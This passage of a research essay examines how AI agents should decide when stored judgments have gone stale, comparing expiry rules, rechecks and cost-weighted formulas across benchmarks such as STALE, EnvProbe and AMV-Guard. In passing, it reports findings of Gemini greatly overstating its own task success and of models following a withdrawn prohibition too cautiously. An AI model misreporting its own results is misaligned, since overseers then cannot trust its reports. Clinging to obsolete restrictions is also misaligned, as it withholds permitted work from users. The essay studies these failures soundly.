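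Asking a person to approve everything again is much slower. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that too many requests tire people out and lead them to grant broad, lasting permissions, while too few leave outdated permissions in force. If an agent asks the patient to reconfirm the trip at every step, the patient may well tell it to stop asking, which would leave it with permission to book a taxi whatever changes. It makes more sense for software to recheck the facts behind an approval each time and ask the person again only when one of those facts has changed.

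### Limits of a last-moment check

Almost any recheck leaves some gap before the action, and many actions take effect well after the agent commits to them. An agent may order a taxi at 11:00 that reaches the clinic at 11:40. If a flood is closing roads, the route can become impassable before the taxi arrives, however carefully the agent checked at 11:00. The agent should therefore keep checking for as long as it can still change course. Quéguiner recounts a NATO briefing from April 1999 about a pilot who noticed a church near the target after launching a guided weapon. The pilot steered the weapon away, and it exploded in the woods.

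Sometimes nobody can recheck in time. Military planners call targets that appear suddenly and may soon be gone "emerging targets". Attackers must assess these faster, using criteria they set in advance, though Quéguiner insists that even this faster assessment must leave room for practical precautions. In the 2003 Iraq war, according to reporting that Quéguiner cites, assessments of likely civilian harm usually worked rather well for planned targets but not for emerging ones.

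A late check also doesn't help if it only consults a record based on an old observation. The case for checking at the moment of action is much stronger when the agent can consult an authoritative record, such as the clinic's own bookings.

When an agent checks many facts, its earlier results age while it checks the rest. If a trip depends on 20 facts and each recheck takes 1.5 seconds, the first result is nearly half a minute old by the time the agent finishes the last check. To keep the total risk of relying on outdated results low, the agent should check the slowest-changing facts first and the fastest-changing ones last. For example, it might confirm a clinic's address before checking whether the noon appointment is free.

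An agent that checks only at the end may also waste a lot of work. It could spend an hour planning a journey before discovering that the clinic moved the session yesterday. The final check prevents the wrong booking, but an earlier one would also have prevented the wasted hour.

### When the agent cannot recheck

When the clinic's portal is offline, the agent can wait if the portal is likely to return soon and the appointment is days away, but waiting is a poor choice if the last free slot may be taken in the meantime. The agent should also limit how long it waits. Jiang and colleagues note that an agent that keeps retrying an expired step, such as entering a one-time code, can get stuck or locked out. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) points out that a timeout can leave the outcome unknown, so after one the agent should check whether the attempt succeeded before trying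 again, to avoid booking the same taxi twice.

A reversible step lets the work continue. The agent could book a taxi with free cancellation and check the address again before the cancellation deadline. In coding tasks that Santos-Grueiro ran with three of the models, the software blocked the agents from publishing code to the live service after the owner had silently withdrawn approval. In eleven of twelve cases, the agents published it to a test environment instead. They had separate permission to do this, and their instructions named it as the fallback. An agent without that permission and a named fallback might find no safe alternative, or choose one that nobody had authorized.

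The agent can also ask someone who may know more. Quéguiner describes an aircrew that has orders to destroy a command centre but sees a protective emblem, such as a red cross, on the building. The crew must suspend the attack, report what it has seen and ask for confirmation that the target is military. Without confirmation, the attack must remain suspended. An agent should likewise not treat silence as permission. If it gets an answer, it should find out when the person last checked, because a receptionist answering from memory, for example, may have older information than the agent.

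Stating the judgment's age works best when the agent is answering a question. If the patient asks where the session is, the agent can reply that the portal listed the old address on Monday and that the agent could not reach it today. The patient can then decide whether to call the clinic. The same note helps little if the agent has already booked a non-refundable taxi.

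## The view that judgments should stand until there is evidence of change

On the third view, an agent keeps acting on a judgment until something indicates that the world has changed. The judgment doesn't expire after a set time, and the agent doesn't need to recheck it just before acting. An agent that read the clinic's address on Monday would book Wednesday's taxi without reopening the portal, unless an email or a remark from the patient suggested that the session had moved.

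The best argument for this view is that an agent that doubted everything could not act. Most facts stay true for longer than most tasks take. If an agent stores 1,000 facts that each change about once in 1,000 days, rechecking them all daily would take 1,000 checks to find about one change. Every recheck also relies on judgments that the agent has not rechecked. To reopen the portal, it has to assume that the portal's web address and its password still work, and that the patient still uses this clinic. If it had to confirm each of those first, it would never get to the taxi.

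### The frame problem

AI researchers ran into this difficulty when they first tried to describe a changing world in logic. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) worked through a proof that one person could get into conversation with another by telephone. They had to assume that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number in the phone book, because nothing in the logic ruled out its disappearance. With n actions and m changeable facts, they might have needed mn such statements, or 10,000 for 50 actions and 200 facts. They called this the frame problem.

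The usual remedy is to have the agent assume by default that a fact still holds unless it knows of an event that changes it. The designer then has to list only what each action changes. This works well in a puzzle or a simulated warehouse, where the agent knows of every action that could affect the facts. But a clinic's staff can move a session without the agent knowing, and the agent will then keep the old address just as it keeps the facts that are still true.

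### Beliefs that depend on reasons

*A Truth Maintenance System* (Doyle, 1979) describes a program that stores the reasons for each belief. When a belief loses all its reasons, the program withdraws it, along with any beliefs that depended on it and have no other independent reason.

*A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2026) gives an example of why this matters for agents. A user is free on Friday afternoon, so the agent concludes that a review at 3 pm is feasible and prepares to schedule it. The user then mentions a flight that afternoon but doesn't mention the review. An agent without a record of its reasons might correct its belief that the user is free and still schedule the review, whereas Doyle's program would also withdraw the belief that the review is feasible.

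In Doyle's system, a program can also hold one belief because it lacks another. It can believe that the session is in the old building because it has no belief that the session has moved. If it comes to believe that the session has moved, it drops the old belief. This is exactly the third view. The view's weakness is that the session may have moved without the program coming to believe it.

### Correcting a mistake and recording a change

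New information can conflict with an old belief because the belief was always wrong or because the world has changed. In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, Katsuno and Mendelzon (1991) argued that these cases need different operations. An agent revises its beliefs when it learns more about an unchanged world, and updates them when the world changes.

Suppose an agent knows that exactly one of a clinic's two sites is open, but not which one. If it learns that the north site has been open all along, it can conclude that the south site is closed.

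Suppose instead the agent learns that a manager has just ensured that the north site is open, whatever was open before. It has to update each possibility separately. If only the north site was open, nothing has changed, but if only the south site was open, both are open now. The agent therefore knows that the north site is open but not whether the south site is. If it treated the news as a revision, it would wrongly conclude that the south site is closed and send nobody there.

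*A Knowledge-Based Framework for Belief Change, Part II* (1994) found that Katsuno and Mendelzon's notion of update depends on several strong assumptions that may limit its use in AI. An agent often can't tell whether to update a belief because the world changed or correct one that was wrong from the start. If the portal shows a different address on Wednesday, the clinic may have moved, or the agent may have misread the page on Monday. A saved copy of Monday's page would show which happened, which is a good reason to keep old observations instead of overwriting them.

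### Whether models recognize evidence of change

The third view only works if agents recognize evidence of change. Chao and colleagues built their STALE test around implicit conflicts, their term for cases where a new message makes an old memory out of date without explicitly contradicting it. In a Type I conflict, both messages concern the same attribute, as when the user moved from Seattle to Portland. In a Type II conflict, a change in one attribute undermines a belief about another, as when a broken leg casts doubt on the belief that the user cycles to work.

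The test was built from 104 everyday attributes, such as a person's commute or bedtime. Language models wrote an old statement about each attribute and a later message that implicitly invalidated it, and human experts reviewed the results. This produced 400 scenarios. Each pair of conversations was then hidden among unrelated ones, in histories of up to 150,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read.

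Each scenario has three probes, which makes 1,200 queries in total:

- State resolution asks directly whether the old belief still holds, such as whether the user still commutes by bike.
- Premise resistance takes the old belief for granted, for example by asking for a maintenance plan because the user rides every day. The model has to correct the assumption.
- Implicit policy adaptation is an ordinary request that mentions neither the old belief nor the new event, such as asking for a commute plan for this week.

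The table gives the percentage of queries each system passed, with Type I before Type II. The last row is CUPMEM, a prototype memory system that Chao and colleagues built in response to the other results.

| System | State resolution | Premise resistance | Policy adaptation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 92.0 / 69.0 | 30.0 / 14.0 | 71.0 / 55.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0 / 42.0 | 4.0 / 3.5 | 39.0 / 23.0 | 31.3 |
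| LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1.0 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 / 9.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 29.0 / 17.0 | 15.7 |
| CUPMEM | 91.0 / 89.0 | 78.0 / 75.0 | 32.0 / 43.0 | 68.0 |

Gemini-3.1-pro scored 55.2%, the highest of the existing systems. It nearly always recognized a Type I change when asked directly, but it usually accepted the old belief when a question assumed it. This is a serious weakness in an agent, because users' instructions are full of assumptions. For example, a patient who asks for a taxi "to the clinic on Mill Street" assumes that the clinic is still there.

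Newer models probably do better. In *HEAMS*, Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) ran the STALE scenarios with GPT-5.6 Luna and got 69.8% by putting the history directly into the model's context. The best dedicated memory system they tested with the same model got 56.5%. They used their own prompts and a different model as judge, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of Chao and colleagues. Reading the history also used about 238,000 tokens per query, compared with about 6,700 for the best memory system.

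### Revising memory when the evidence arrives

Chao and colleagues examined why LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems they tested, failed. When new evidence came in, LightMem's search found the corresponding old memory in 60.5% of cases, but the system marked only 3.3% of those old memories as needing an update. It therefore kept the old memories alongside the new ones. Even when LightMem retrieved the new evidence for a query that assumed the old belief, it failed 99% of the time.

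CUPMEM tries to settle such conflicts when it stores the new information. In the case of the broken leg, it would work roughly as follows:

1. It extracts the change in the user's health from the new conversation.
2. It searches for memories that the change might affect, both in the same category and in related ones, such as daily routines.
3. For each memory it finds, a language model decides whether to keep it, mark it as stale, replace it or mark the current state as unknown. A broken leg makes cycling unlikely but doesn't reveal how the user now gets to work, so "unknown" may be the right choice here.
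4. When a query arrives, the system bases its answer only on memories that are still active, and it rejects assumptions that rest on stale ones.

CUPMEM scored 68.0% with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 8.7% for the model alone. It improved most at resisting outdated premises, where the model alone scored zero. CUPMEM did worse than Gemini-3.1-pro on implicit policy adaptation, so it seems better at blocking an outdated assumption than at working out what to do instead. It relies on a fixed set of categories, and each scenario contains only one change. It cost about $0.37 per scenario, compared with $0.02 for LightMem.

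*MoM* (2026) gives further evidence for settling a conflict once and recording the result. In one test, two reports give different locations for the same object, nothing indicates which is right, and a later check settles the matter. After the check, a memory that recorded the conflict and then its resolution gave the right location 97.9% of the time. With only the raw records, which the model had to interpret again for every query, the answer was right 57.1% of the time.

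### Tracing what depends on a changed fact

*PACMI* describes a system that applies Doyle's idea to memories written in ordinary language. It links memories that support one another and gives each memory one of four states. In its example, when an agent learns that a hotel has sold out, the memory that the hotel had rooms becomes "superseded". A claim that relied on that memory becomes "needs verification", and a decision that used the claim becomes "historical-only". Memories that don't depend on the hotel stay "active", even if their wording is similar. A memory that needs verification may still be true, so this state resembles expiry, except that the system ranks such memories lower instead of forbidding their use.

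On 300 questions, the system made 3 errors, while the best alternative made 29. The whole difference came from questions that assumed an outdated fact. When the researchers turned off the tracing of dependent memories, errors rose only from 3 to 11, which could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Removing the check for outdated assumptions had a much larger effect, raising errors from 3 to 50 on the 100 questions that contained such an assumption. A different system, which let a language model rewrite memories in place, answered only 42% of questions about the past correctly because it had overwritten the old values.

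Each test case had only six old memories, and the system could show the model five entries at a time, so the model usually saw the new evidence anyway. Tracing might matter more in a large memory. But the benchmark supplied the links between memories, and finding those is a large part of the problem in practice.

Wang and colleagues tried to infer the links. For each pair of memories that might be connected, their system uses a language model to judge whether the second would still hold if the first were no longer true. If the second would clearly fail, the system records a strict dependency, and a later change to the first can invalidate the second. If the first only contributes some support, the system marks the second as uncertain. The system looks for other support before it invalidates a memory.

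They wrote 50 test cases. On the 40 in which a change had consequences for other memories, the system scored 79.5% on a measure that penalizes both missed consequences and false alarms. Their reimplementation of CUPMEM scored 64.3% and used about seven times as many tokens. When they removed the question about whether the second memory would survive, the system's rate of wrongly invalidating memories rose from 5.2% to 19.0%. An agent that distrusts every memory related to a change rechecks far too much, which is the problem the third view was meant to avoid. The first search for links found only 62.5% of the true ones. On STALE, which covers many more cases, the system scored about the same as CUPMEM, at 52.0% against 51.7%.

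### Old and new facts in the same context

An agent can receive evidence of a change and still answer with the old fact. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* by giving a model a memory of statements numbered from oldest to newest. The memory might first name Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and later name Thomas Kyd. They instructed the model to rely only on the memory and treat higher-numbered statements as replacements.

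For each of 74 questions, researchers gave each model the newest fact and three unrelated statements, then replaced one of the unrelated statements with the outdated fact. Accuracy fell from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. In all 50 cases where the swap turned a right answer into a wrong one, the model gave the outdated value. The effect may be smaller for ordinary facts, because many of the outdated values in this test matched common knowledge and the new ones contradicted it. Both models were also small by current standards.

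*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) found a similar problem with 892 real facts that had changed, such as which team an athlete played for. A search for the statement most similar to the question returned an outdated version 53.0% of the time. Sorting the top two results by date put the current version first 92.5% of the time, but left the old one in the context. Murshed also compared two memory policies that always returned the same statement first, but only one of them kept outdated versions. When the text had no dates, removing the outdated versions improved the accuracy of answers by 29.5 percentage points with one model and 65.6 with another. Accuracy therefore depends on whether the model sees the old fact, as well as on which statement comes first.

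### The case for fixed rules

Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Don't Ask the LLM to Track Freshness*, argued that ordinary code should choose between old and new facts. In their method, a language model picks out the statements that answer the question, and a line of code selects the one with the highest number. Compared with a standard pipeline, this raised accuracy by 10.8 points on average and by 21 points in the longest histories (about 262,000 tokens). Code makes this comparison reliably, whereas a model that also has to search, interpret and write an answer can easily get it wrong.

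A revised version, *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory* (2026), tested the final step separately. Using code instead of a model to make the final choice added only 2.0 points on average and nothing in the longest histories. Most of the improvement came from picking out the relevant statements first, after which the model could usually choose the newest one itself. The original title was therefore too strong. There is still a good case for using a fixed rule for consequential actions, because it always makes the same choice from the same candidates and an auditor can test it separately.

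Choosing the newest value is also the wrong rule for some questions. On 45 questions about long chat histories, the rule-based method got 26 right and the ordinary method got 29. One of the questions the rule-based method missed asked for the previous value, so the newest value could not be correct.

The rule should also compare the dates of observations, not the dates of entries. Otherwise, an old address copied into a recent summary will override a newer observation. When the evidence is too weak, a system can leave the conflict open. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that a rule-based system of this kind made 67.8% fewer wrong overwrites on one test, and 45.3% fewer on another, than always keeping the last entry. But it resolved fewer conflicts, and an agent still has to recheck or wait when it leaves one open.

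### Evidence that the agent misses

All these methods need some evidence. STALE always includes the message that reveals the change, so an agent could score perfectly and still not notice that a clinic had moved without telling anyone. Some changes leave no trace in the agent's context, and under the third view, a judgment affected by such a change would remain as valid after ten years as after an hour. The view is hard to accept without some limit on how long an agent can assume nothing has changed because it has seen no evidence of change.

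Sometimes evidence of change exists but goes somewhere the agent doesn't look. A clinic might notify the patient by text message while the agent checks only email. *TRACE* (2026) adapts STALE to test this situation with several agents. One agent leaves after seeing the old evidence, the others process the later conversations, and the first agent then returns to answer questions. Organizations can have the same problem, as when an analyst's note about a building never reaches the target database.

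An agent can also receive the evidence without connecting it to the old judgment. Murshed tested how well memory systems match statements about the same fact when later statements shorten a name, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard". A method that looked for the full name gave the current value first for 97.2% of questions when every statement used the full name, but for only 16.9% when later ones used short forms. A method based on similar wording fell from 85.9% to 51.3%. Recognizing the change isn't always enough. Murshed found that Graphiti, a widely used memory system, marks old facts as invalid when it stores new ones, but its default search doesn't use those marks.

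Better models should recognize more of the evidence they receive, but they can't use a text message that went only to the patient or a notice that nobody sent.

### Subscriptions and change notices

One reply is that designers can arrange for the agent to be told about changes. The clinic's portal could notify the agent whenever staff edit an appointment, much as pilots receive notices about closed runways. If the notices are reliable, not receiving one is good evidence that nothing has changed.

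The constant-rate model shows how good. Suppose a fact changes at an average rate r, and the agent receives notice of a share q of those changes, whatever their timing. After a time t without a notice, the chance that the fact has not changed is

e^(−(1 − q)rt).

Suppose something changes on average once every 50 days. If an agent is notified of 90% of changes, the chance that nothing has changed after ten days without a notice is 0.98, compared with 0.82 if it is never notified. After a year without a notice, the chance is only 0.48. Unless the agent is notified of every change, its judgments still go out of date, only more slowly, so it still needs an expiry date, though it can set a much later one.

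The calculation assumes that notices fail independently, but a flood that closes roads may also cut off the service that reports closures. The agent then receives no notices just when many of its judgments are becoming stale. So that the agent can detect this, the service can send a short signal every minute even when nothing has changed. If the agent misses three signals in a row, it should treat all judgments that depend on the service as expired and recheck each one when it needs it. The time limit then applies to the connection instead of to each fact, so one signal can cover thousands of judgments.

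Even a working subscription misses changes that are never recorded at its source. If a school moves into a former barracks and nobody updates the register of buildings, the regular signals will still show that the connection works.

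## The view that expiry should depend on the cost of being wrong

A judgment can be recent enough for one act and too old for another. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, give the example of an agent that stored a customer's shipping address sixty days ago and has seen nothing to contradict it. The agent should send routine printed documents without confirming the address, because confirming it would cost more than a mistake. Before sending something valuable there, it should confirm the address, and if it can't, it shouldn't send the parcel.

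On the fourth view, expiry depends on the act as well as the judgment. Setting a lifetime by age alone or waiting for evidence of change would treat the two parcels alike, since there is no such evidence in either case. Checking before every act would protect the valuable parcel but delay the documents. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) similarly argues that trust in a memory should be "a runtime decision, not a property of the stored item".

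### Deriving the expiry time

Suppose an agent is about to act on a judgment it last checked t days ago. Under the constant-rate model, the chance the judgment is stale is 1 − e^(−rt). Let L be the loss from acting on a stale judgment, c the cost of a recheck, and q the chance that a recheck catches a change if one has happened.

- If the agent acts without rechecking, its expected loss is (1 − e^(−rt))L.
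- If it rechecks first, it pays c and suffers the loss only when the recheck misses a change. Its expected loss is c + (1 − e^(−rt))(1 − q)L.

The recheck is worth making once (1 − e^(−rt))qL exceeds c. Solving for t gives the moment at which the judgment expires:

t = −ln(1 − c/(qL))/r.

Suppose something changes once every 50 days on average (r = 0.02 per day), and a recheck costs 5 and catches 90% of changes. The judgment expires after about 13 hours if a mistake would cost 500, and after about 16 days if it would cost 20. If a mistake would cost less than about 5.60, the judgment never expires, because a recheck would cost more than it would save on average, even if a change were certain. If a mistake would cost 50,000, the judgment expires after eight minutes, which in practice means checking just before each act, as the second view recommends.

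If the agent's estimate of r is off by a factor of ten, so is the expiry time. Suppose the true rate is 0.2 per day and the agent uses 0.02. When the loss is 500, the chance that the judgment is stale after 13 hours is about 11%, not the 1% the agent calculates, and a recheck costing 5 would save about 48 on average. When the loss is 20, the agent waits 16 days to recheck something that changes every five days on average, and by then the judgment has a 96% chance of being stale.

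Overestimating r loses less than underestimating it. If the true rate is 0.002, an agent that overestimates it and faces a loss of 500 rechecks after 13 hours when it could have waited five and a half days, which wastes about 4.50. A needless recheck never wastes more than its own cost, while skipping a necessary one can lose up to 445 on average. An agent that is unsure of r should therefore use the higher estimate when the stakes are high.

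### When a recheck is not enough

The derivation assumes a steady rate of change and changes that don't reverse. It also assumes that rechecks never raise false alarms, and that an agent that discovers a change can avoid the whole loss. Losses and costs have to be in the same units. The derivation uses only averages, so an agent whose owner could not survive a loss of 500 should recheck sooner than the formula's result.

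The formula also gives a misleading result when rechecks are poor. Suppose the agent can recheck only by consulting a database that people rarely update, so that q is 0.01. With a loss of 500, qL then equals c, and the judgment never expires because the recheck is nearly useless. The judgment may still be far too risky to act on, so the agent needs a third option: declining to act.

Wang and colleagues include this option in their analysis. Suppose a judgment has a 20% chance of being false, declining means a loss of 10 units, and a check means a loss of 1 unit and gives the right answer 90% of the time. Under their rule, the agent should act at once if the loss from a mistake would be below 20 units, check first if it would be between 20 and 320, and decline without checking if it would be higher. A judgment that the check confirms still has a 2.7% chance of being false. Once that remaining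 risk is nearly as bad as declining, the check isn't worth making. If the check were perfectly reliable and still meant a loss of 1 unit, the agent should always check before a grave act, however large the possible loss.

### The value of information

Decision theorists call the benefit of a check its value of information, which is the expected loss from the agent's best choice now minus the expected loss from its best choice after looking. In the simple rule above, this value is (1 − e^(−rt))qL. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) explains that it is never negative for a single decision maker, because the agent can always ignore a free observation.

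Checking has no value if the same action would be best whatever the agent found. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) states this condition formally. Suppose a clinic has moved a session to another building that shares an entrance with the old one. A taxi should go to that entrance either way, so an agent booking one gains nothing by checking which building the session is in, however old its information is.

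The same reasoning exposes a weakness in version checks, which block an action if the record has changed since the agent read it. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent about to promote a saved copy of some data to live use. An audit entry and a failed validation both change the copy's version number, but only the failed validation makes it unsafe to promote.

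In database trials with 1,600 harmless changes, a version check blocked 80% of the actions, while a check of the specific conditions that made each action safe blocked none. The condition check also prevented every unsafe action that those conditions covered, but it missed all five hazards outside them. The version check is therefore the better choice when a mistake would be grave and the designer can't list everything that could make the action unsafe.

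An agent that ignores the value of information can also gather too much of it. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) describes two versions of a model that paid to inspect options and then chose one. Both found the same leading option early. The untrained version inspected all 14 options, paid 134 and ended with a net loss of about 41. The trained version stopped after eight inspections costing 27, chose the same option and ended with a net gain of about 66.

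### Planning more than one check

The simple rule compares acting now with making one recheck. The fuller version is planning under partial observation. The agent cannot see the state of the world directly, so it assigns a probability to each possible state, and at every step it either gathers more information or commits to an action.

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) illustrates this with a game in which one of several boxes holds a prize. Each look inside a box multiplies the eventual reward by a fixed factor. If that factor is 0.9, the best policy is to commit once some box has a probability above 0.9 of holding the prize, and otherwise to look in the most likely box. Even a small model, Qwen3-8B, could follow this policy when given the probabilities. In more realistic question-answering and coding tasks, agents made these trade-offs better when the prompt included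 explicit probability estimates.

Evaluating checks one at a time can fail badly. If an act depends on two doubtful facts, confirming only one may not be enough to show that the act is safe, so neither check seems worth making on its own. In one configuration of AMV-Guard, the system that Wang and colleagues built on their analysis, evaluating checks in pairs raised the share of safe actions allowed from 17% to 100%, while still allowing no harmful ones.

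A recheck can also pay off in later tasks. Wu, Ding and Huang (2026), in *ERRAND*, multiply the value of resolving a doubt by how often the agent uses the judgment and by how long the answer will stay good enough to act on. Their formula for that time allows for changes that reverse. If something changes away from its recorded state at rate λ and back at rate μ, the chance that the record is wrong drifts towards w = λ/(λ + μ). After a fresh check, the time until it reaches a threshold p is

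(1/(λ + μ)) ln(w/(w − p)).

If the threshold is c/(qL), as in the simple rule, and both rates are 0.02 per day, a judgment with a loss of 500 still expires after about 13 hours, while one with a loss of 20 lasts 20 days instead of 16. Reversals hardly matter when the loss is 500, because the judgment expires long before a change has had much time to reverse.

### Counting only the time spent wrong

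When an agent relies continuously on a judgment, such as that a machine's temperature is normal, the loss depends on how long the judgment stays wrong. Sensor network engineers often measure the age of information, which *Optimizing Information Freshness in Two-Hop Status Update Systems under a Resource Constraint* (2020) defines as the time since the source generated the last update that arrived.

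In *The Age of Incorrect Information*, Maatouk, Kriouile and colleagues (2019) object that the age of information keeps growing even while the receiver's information is correct. Counting errors instead gives every moment of error the same penalty, even when the damage gets worse with time, as it does when a machine overheats. Their alternative, the age of incorrect information, starts to grow only when the record becomes wrong, like Cho and Garcia-Molina's measure of a copy's age. They also allow other versions, such as a penalty that grows exponentially or one that ignores small errors.

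An agent can't read this age off a clock, but it can use the expected age to choose how often to check. Suppose the harm per day is a times the number of days the judgment has been wrong. If the agent checks at a regular interval I that is short compared with the usual time between changes, the expected harm per interval is about arI³/6. Adding the cost c of a recheck and dividing by I gives the average cost per day, which is lowest when

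I = (3c/(ar))^(1/3).

With r = 0.02, c = 5 and a = 50, the agent should check about every two and a half days. Because of the cube root, a tenfold error in r changes this interval by a factor of only about 2.2. A bad estimate of the change rate therefore matters much less for continuous monitoring than for a decision about a single act.

### EnvProbe

Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, built a system called EnvProbe that chooses which judgments an agent should recheck while it works. Before each step, it gives every stored judgment four scores between 0 and 1:

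- Task criticality is the judgment's importance to the task, relative to the most important judgment.
- Dependency relevance is how directly the agent's next proposed action depends on the judgment.
- Staleness, in Song and Cai's sense, is the agent's estimate of how many steps ago it last checked, divided by ten and capped at 1.
- Uncertainty is one minus the agent's stated confidence.

EnvProbe adds the four scores. If the highest total reaches a threshold and the agent has probes left, the agent checks the judgment with that total and then plans again. A probe always returns the true value but takes a step that the agent could have used for the task.

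The first two scores roughly represent the cost of being wrong, and the last two roughly represent the chance of being wrong. The expiry rule multiplies chance by cost, but EnvProbe adds the scores, so an old and uncertain judgment can trigger a probe even if being wrong about it would hardly matter.

Song and Cai tested EnvProbe in three simulated worlds. One was procedural, and its tools depended on each other and changed state. The other two were spatial. In one, objects moved and locks changed, and in the other, routes opened and closed. They compared seven policies: never probing, probing at random, probing at fixed intervals, probing whatever the agent reported least confidence in, EnvProbe itself, EnvProbe with a second model that could overrule its choice, and an oracle with information on which judgments were wrong. Every agent used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

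In the procedural world, 43.1% of the agent's judgments were correct at the end of a run with EnvProbe, compared with 31.3% when it probed at fixed intervals. In the spatial worlds, the figures were 34.1% and 30.3%. The gain in the procedural world depended mainly on the scores for importance and dependency. Accuracy there fell to 27.1% without the importance score and to 31.0% without the dependency score. When Song and Cai dropped both of the agent's self-reported scores, confidence and estimated age, accuracy rose to 49.1%. The confidence score seems to have been the main one lowering accuracy, since dropping only the estimated age reduced accuracy slightly, to 40.5%.

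Some reported numbers are hard to reconcile. In one spatial comparison, an agent that never probed scored 38.7% and one that probed according to its own uncertainty scored 35.2%, but the uncertainty-based agent scored 30.3% in another comparison. The 38.7% is also higher than EnvProbe's spatial score. In the procedural world, the share of EnvProbe's probes that corrected an error is zero, and the oracle's rate of useful probes is also zero, which Song and Cai attribute to limitations in the scoring. There is fairly good evidence that structural information helps in the procedural world, but the spatial results are too inconsistent to support much.

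### Rechecking and finishing the task

Without the confidence score, EnvProbe's accuracy in the procedural world rose from 43.1% to 48.8%, but the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 20.5% to 8.2%. Song and Cai explain this as a trade-off between correcting judgments and acting. Suppose an agent has H steps, makes P probes and needs K effective actions to succeed, and each action is effective with a chance of at most η. They prove that its chance of success is at most

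η(H − P)/K,

or 1 if that is smaller.

With 30 steps, 12 effective actions needed and η at 0.5, the limit is 100% for an agent that never probes and 83% for one that probes ten times. If those probes improve the agent's choice of actions enough to raise η to 0.6, the limit returns to 100%. Probing can help or hurt, depending on whether what the agent learns makes up for the steps it loses. In the spatial worlds there was no such conflict, and the version with only the two structural scores had the highest accuracy and task success.

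Wang and colleagues found a similar conflict in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. An agent that never checked completed 35.5% of tasks and caused harm in 19.5% of runs. An agent that checked everything possible caused harm in only 8.5% of runs but completed only 11.0% of tasks. AMV-Guard caused harm in 10.0% of runs and completed 28.0% of tasks.

Choosing rechecks well can matter more than making many of them. Wu and colleagues gave an agent 26 facts about a simulated world that then changed without notice. With at most 12 rechecks per 100 steps, their method, which weighs the value of each recheck, succeeded on 71.9% of the relevant steps. An agent that didn't weigh this value succeeded on 61.9% under the same limit. With no limit, the second agent used 70.7% of its steps for rechecks, but its success rate was still 4.5 points below that of their method with the limit. Their method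 used 11.0% of its steps for rechecks when it had no limit.

### Tests on newer models

Wang and colleagues also adapted EnvProbe to Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a 2026 model, and compared it with AMV-Guard on simulated phone tasks such as sending messages. In one experiment they kept the action and the stored information the same and varied only the size of the loss. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each method ran a check, and the percentage in which it went on to act harmfully when the loss was high.

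| Method | Checked at low / medium / high loss | Harmful acts at high loss |
|---|---|---|
| AMV-Guard | 0 / 15.8 / 62.8 | 0 |
| AMV-Guard without the loss term | 15.8 / 15.8 / 15.8 | 64.2 |
| EnvProbe, adapted | 100 / 100 / 100 | 45.0 |
| Age of the information only | 0 / 0 / 0 | 66.4 |

This strongly supports the fourth view at high stakes. But at medium loss, AMV-Guard acted harmfully in 64.2% of cases, no better than without the loss term. The experiment also gave AMV-Guard the size of each loss, which an agent would normally have to estimate.

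*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether models could identify the most important check for themselves. Six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, inherited six memories about a business and could look up the sources of only two. One memory prohibited a discount, but a newer record had withdrawn the prohibition, and the discount was now the tempting choice. The models checked that memory in only about a fifth of runs, and they followed the outdated prohibition in 77.3% of the runs where it no longer applied.

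The models could use the correction once they saw it. When the software replaced one of their two checks with a check of the critical memory, decisions consistent with the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. With four checks instead of two, the models chose the critical memory on their own 88.7% of the time. The failure therefore lay in how they chose what to check when they had few checks, and here it made them too cautious.

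### Change rates and losses that an agent gets wrong

The expiry formula needs accurate inputs, and an agent will often have poor estimates of r. Wu and colleagues tested a policy that set its recheck schedule from published estimates of how long each kind of fact lasts. It succeeded on 68.3% of steps when those estimates fitted the simulated world, but on only 46.7% when the facts changed at very different rates. In their own method, replacing calibrated probabilities with uncalibrated ones lowered performance by 13 points, more than removing any other component did.

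The agent's own confidence is a poor substitute for an estimate of r. Zheng and colleagues found that models' stated confidence was close to useless for telling safe actions from unsafe ones, and 87% of the proposed actions fell in the highest of ten confidence bands. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Gemini estimated after finishing its tasks that it had succeeded in 77% of them, when it had succeeded in 22%. Calibration on past results can help. Ding and colleagues used it to reduce the average gap between confidence and accuracy on factual questions from 0.618 to 0.029. But this required questions with known answers, and an agent seldom has a record of known outcomes for rare and serious events.

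Losses are even harder to estimate. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations leave out reputational damage, delayed effects and harm to people affected indirectly, and that any loss figure reflects a choice about whose losses count. The party burdened by a recheck is often not the one harmed by a mistake. If an agent that selects military targets counts delays to its own side in full but civilian deaths only in part, the formula will make its judgments expire too late.

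Pressure can distort both estimates at once. If the true values are r = 0.02 and L = 500, but an agent in a hurry underestimates each of them tenfold, it will treat a judgment as good for 59 days instead of 13 hours. A deadline also makes the time each recheck takes more valuable, so even applying the formula correctly leads to fewer rechecks. An agent that wants to finish can easily overestimate the value of that time.

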